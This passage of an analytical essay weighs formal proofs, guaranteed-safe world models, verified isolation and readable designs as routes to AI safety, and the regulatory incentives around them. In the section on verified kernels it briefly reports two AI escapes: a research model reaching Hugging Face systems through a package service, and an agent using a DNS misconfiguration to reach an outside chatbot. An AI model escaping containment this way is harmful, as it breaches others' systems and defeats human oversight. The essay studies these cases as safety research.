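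OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. The seL4 team averaged 10,000 lines per person-year, so at their rate the work would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because length doesn't make a proof better and "doesn't crash" is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, that the kernel meets its specification. Claude did prove something closer to that for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

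The speed extends beyond software to mathematics, and beyond RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, to x86, the more complicated design common in PCs and servers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof that covers an entire program running on x86.

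AI models make mistakes when they write proofs, but these mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and makes the model try again if any step is invalid.

Expert systems failed partly because specialists had to write every rule by hand, and formal proof had the same bottleneck. Now the supply of proofs grows with computing power, which removes that bottleneck and makes proof the kind of method that Sutton argued wins in the long run. The results aren't interpretable, since nobody will read 180 million lines, but people only need to understand the specification and trust the checker. However, these proofs are about conventional programs, and no comparable proof exists for Claude itself.

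### What a proof leaves out

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Anthropic's project largely avoided this problem by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into specifications. "Doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, but nobody has an equally exact definition of what it means for an AI agent to help people without harming them.

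Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, and that for many of the harms people fear from AI, nobody has a model or measurements accurate enough to connect the symbols to the world. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and can use worst-case assumptions where it is uncertain. Ammann adds monitoring during operation. If the tank's level rises faster than the model allows, a monitor can detect this and hand control to a simpler backup system.

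These are good answers for a machine with a few well-understood dangers, but assuming the worst can restrict a system too much. If the tank's designers allowed for 5 metres of sudden rain, they would have to keep it about half empty. A general agent might do harm through a false sentence in an email, so a worst-case model could forbid almost everything.

A correct proof of one component doesn't make the whole system safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and traces how errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can each lead to unsafe decisions, so accurate predictions aren't enough to ensure safety. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal proof but notes that verified systems still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "verified".

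Defenders can reply that a verified component can limit the damage from unverified ones. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, finished proving that the kernel isolates programs from one another on a common type of ARM processor. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker who takes over an unimportant program can't use it to reach a critical one. ARIA's new projects include containing AI agents in a similar way.

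Two escapes at OpenAI in 2026 suggest how far this would help. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes both. In July a research model got out through an internal service for downloading software packages and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In September an agent exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address book, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A verified kernel alone would probably not have stopped the September escape, because a kernel enforces whatever permissions people give it. A proof about the whole network might have stopped it, if the proof had covered DNS.

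### Where the conditions for survival hold

In the six scientific cases, readable methods lasted longest where the inputs already had a meaning, relevant data were scarce, someone required explanations, or the methods became part of a hybrid system. The table applies these four conditions to the proposals and includes a fully readable or proven general agent for comparison.

| Use | Meaningful inputs | Scarce data | Someone demands reasons | Place in a hybrid |
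|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about software | Yes, each instruction has a definition | Not relevant, since a proof needs no examples | Sometimes, where security is critical | Yes, an opaque model writes the proof |
| Gatekeeper for a power grid | Yes, voltages and flows | Yes, serious failures are rare | Yes, operators and regulators | Yes, around an opaque controller |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Partly, statements in words | Partly, since few agents have caused serious harm | Not yet | Yes, beside an opaque agent |
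| Readable or proven general agent | No, any text, image or code | No | Rarely | No, it would replace the network |

Power grids look like the most promising physical use. A neural network learns little about a kind of blackout that has never happened, but the equations for electric current still apply to it. Safeguarded AI meets the most conditions when it works on software or on machinery such as power grids. Scientist AI meets fewer, and its chances of competing depend mainly on whether developers want a guardrail.

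Developers can still drop a component after building it into a hybrid system. Speech engineers kept the Markov decoder for several years, then dropped it because a single network made fewer errors. A gatekeeper is somewhat less likely to be dropped, because it provides a guarantee that a more accurate network doesn't. But a developer who cares only about speed and ability could still leave it out.

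A general agent also differs from the scientific cases because it has no single benchmark. A readable model for pneumonia had to match its rivals on one task, but a readable agent would have to match them at programming, translation, research and thousands of other jobs. Preventing rare disasters also does little to raise a benchmark score. If a system fails once in a million runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding no failures, so the system will usually look as safe as one with a proof. A guardrail is easier to compare, because researchers can count the harmful actions it blocks and the harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

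### The price of opacity

Opaque models could also lose ground if they became more expensive to develop safely. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the July escape. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to investigate the DNS escape.

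OpenAI acknowledged in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

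eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the requirements vary with the level of risk. Riskier models may therefore face longer delays, which can be expensive for a company with close rivals. Avoiding those delays might justify part of the safety tax on a readable design, but only if the model's readability helped it pass the safety reviews.

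The reviews don't yet reward readable designs directly. OpenAI tests how easily people can monitor a model, and rates a model more favourably if it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning before it answers. An ordinary opaque network can do that, although its written reasoning may omit some of what it computes. OpenAI has also proposed that all laboratories adopt shared checks, starting with one on monitoring, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how a model would pass. If readable models passed such a check and opaque ones failed, only laboratories with readable models could keep training.

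Current law also gives developers little incentive to build readable general models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. For the most capable general models, both laws focus on how developers assess and manage severe risks, and neither makes compliance easier for readable designs. The EU act does require organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, to be able to interpret a system's output, but a developer may be able to satisfy this with good documentation and a post-hoc explanation. A law that rewarded readable general models would first need a workable test of readability.
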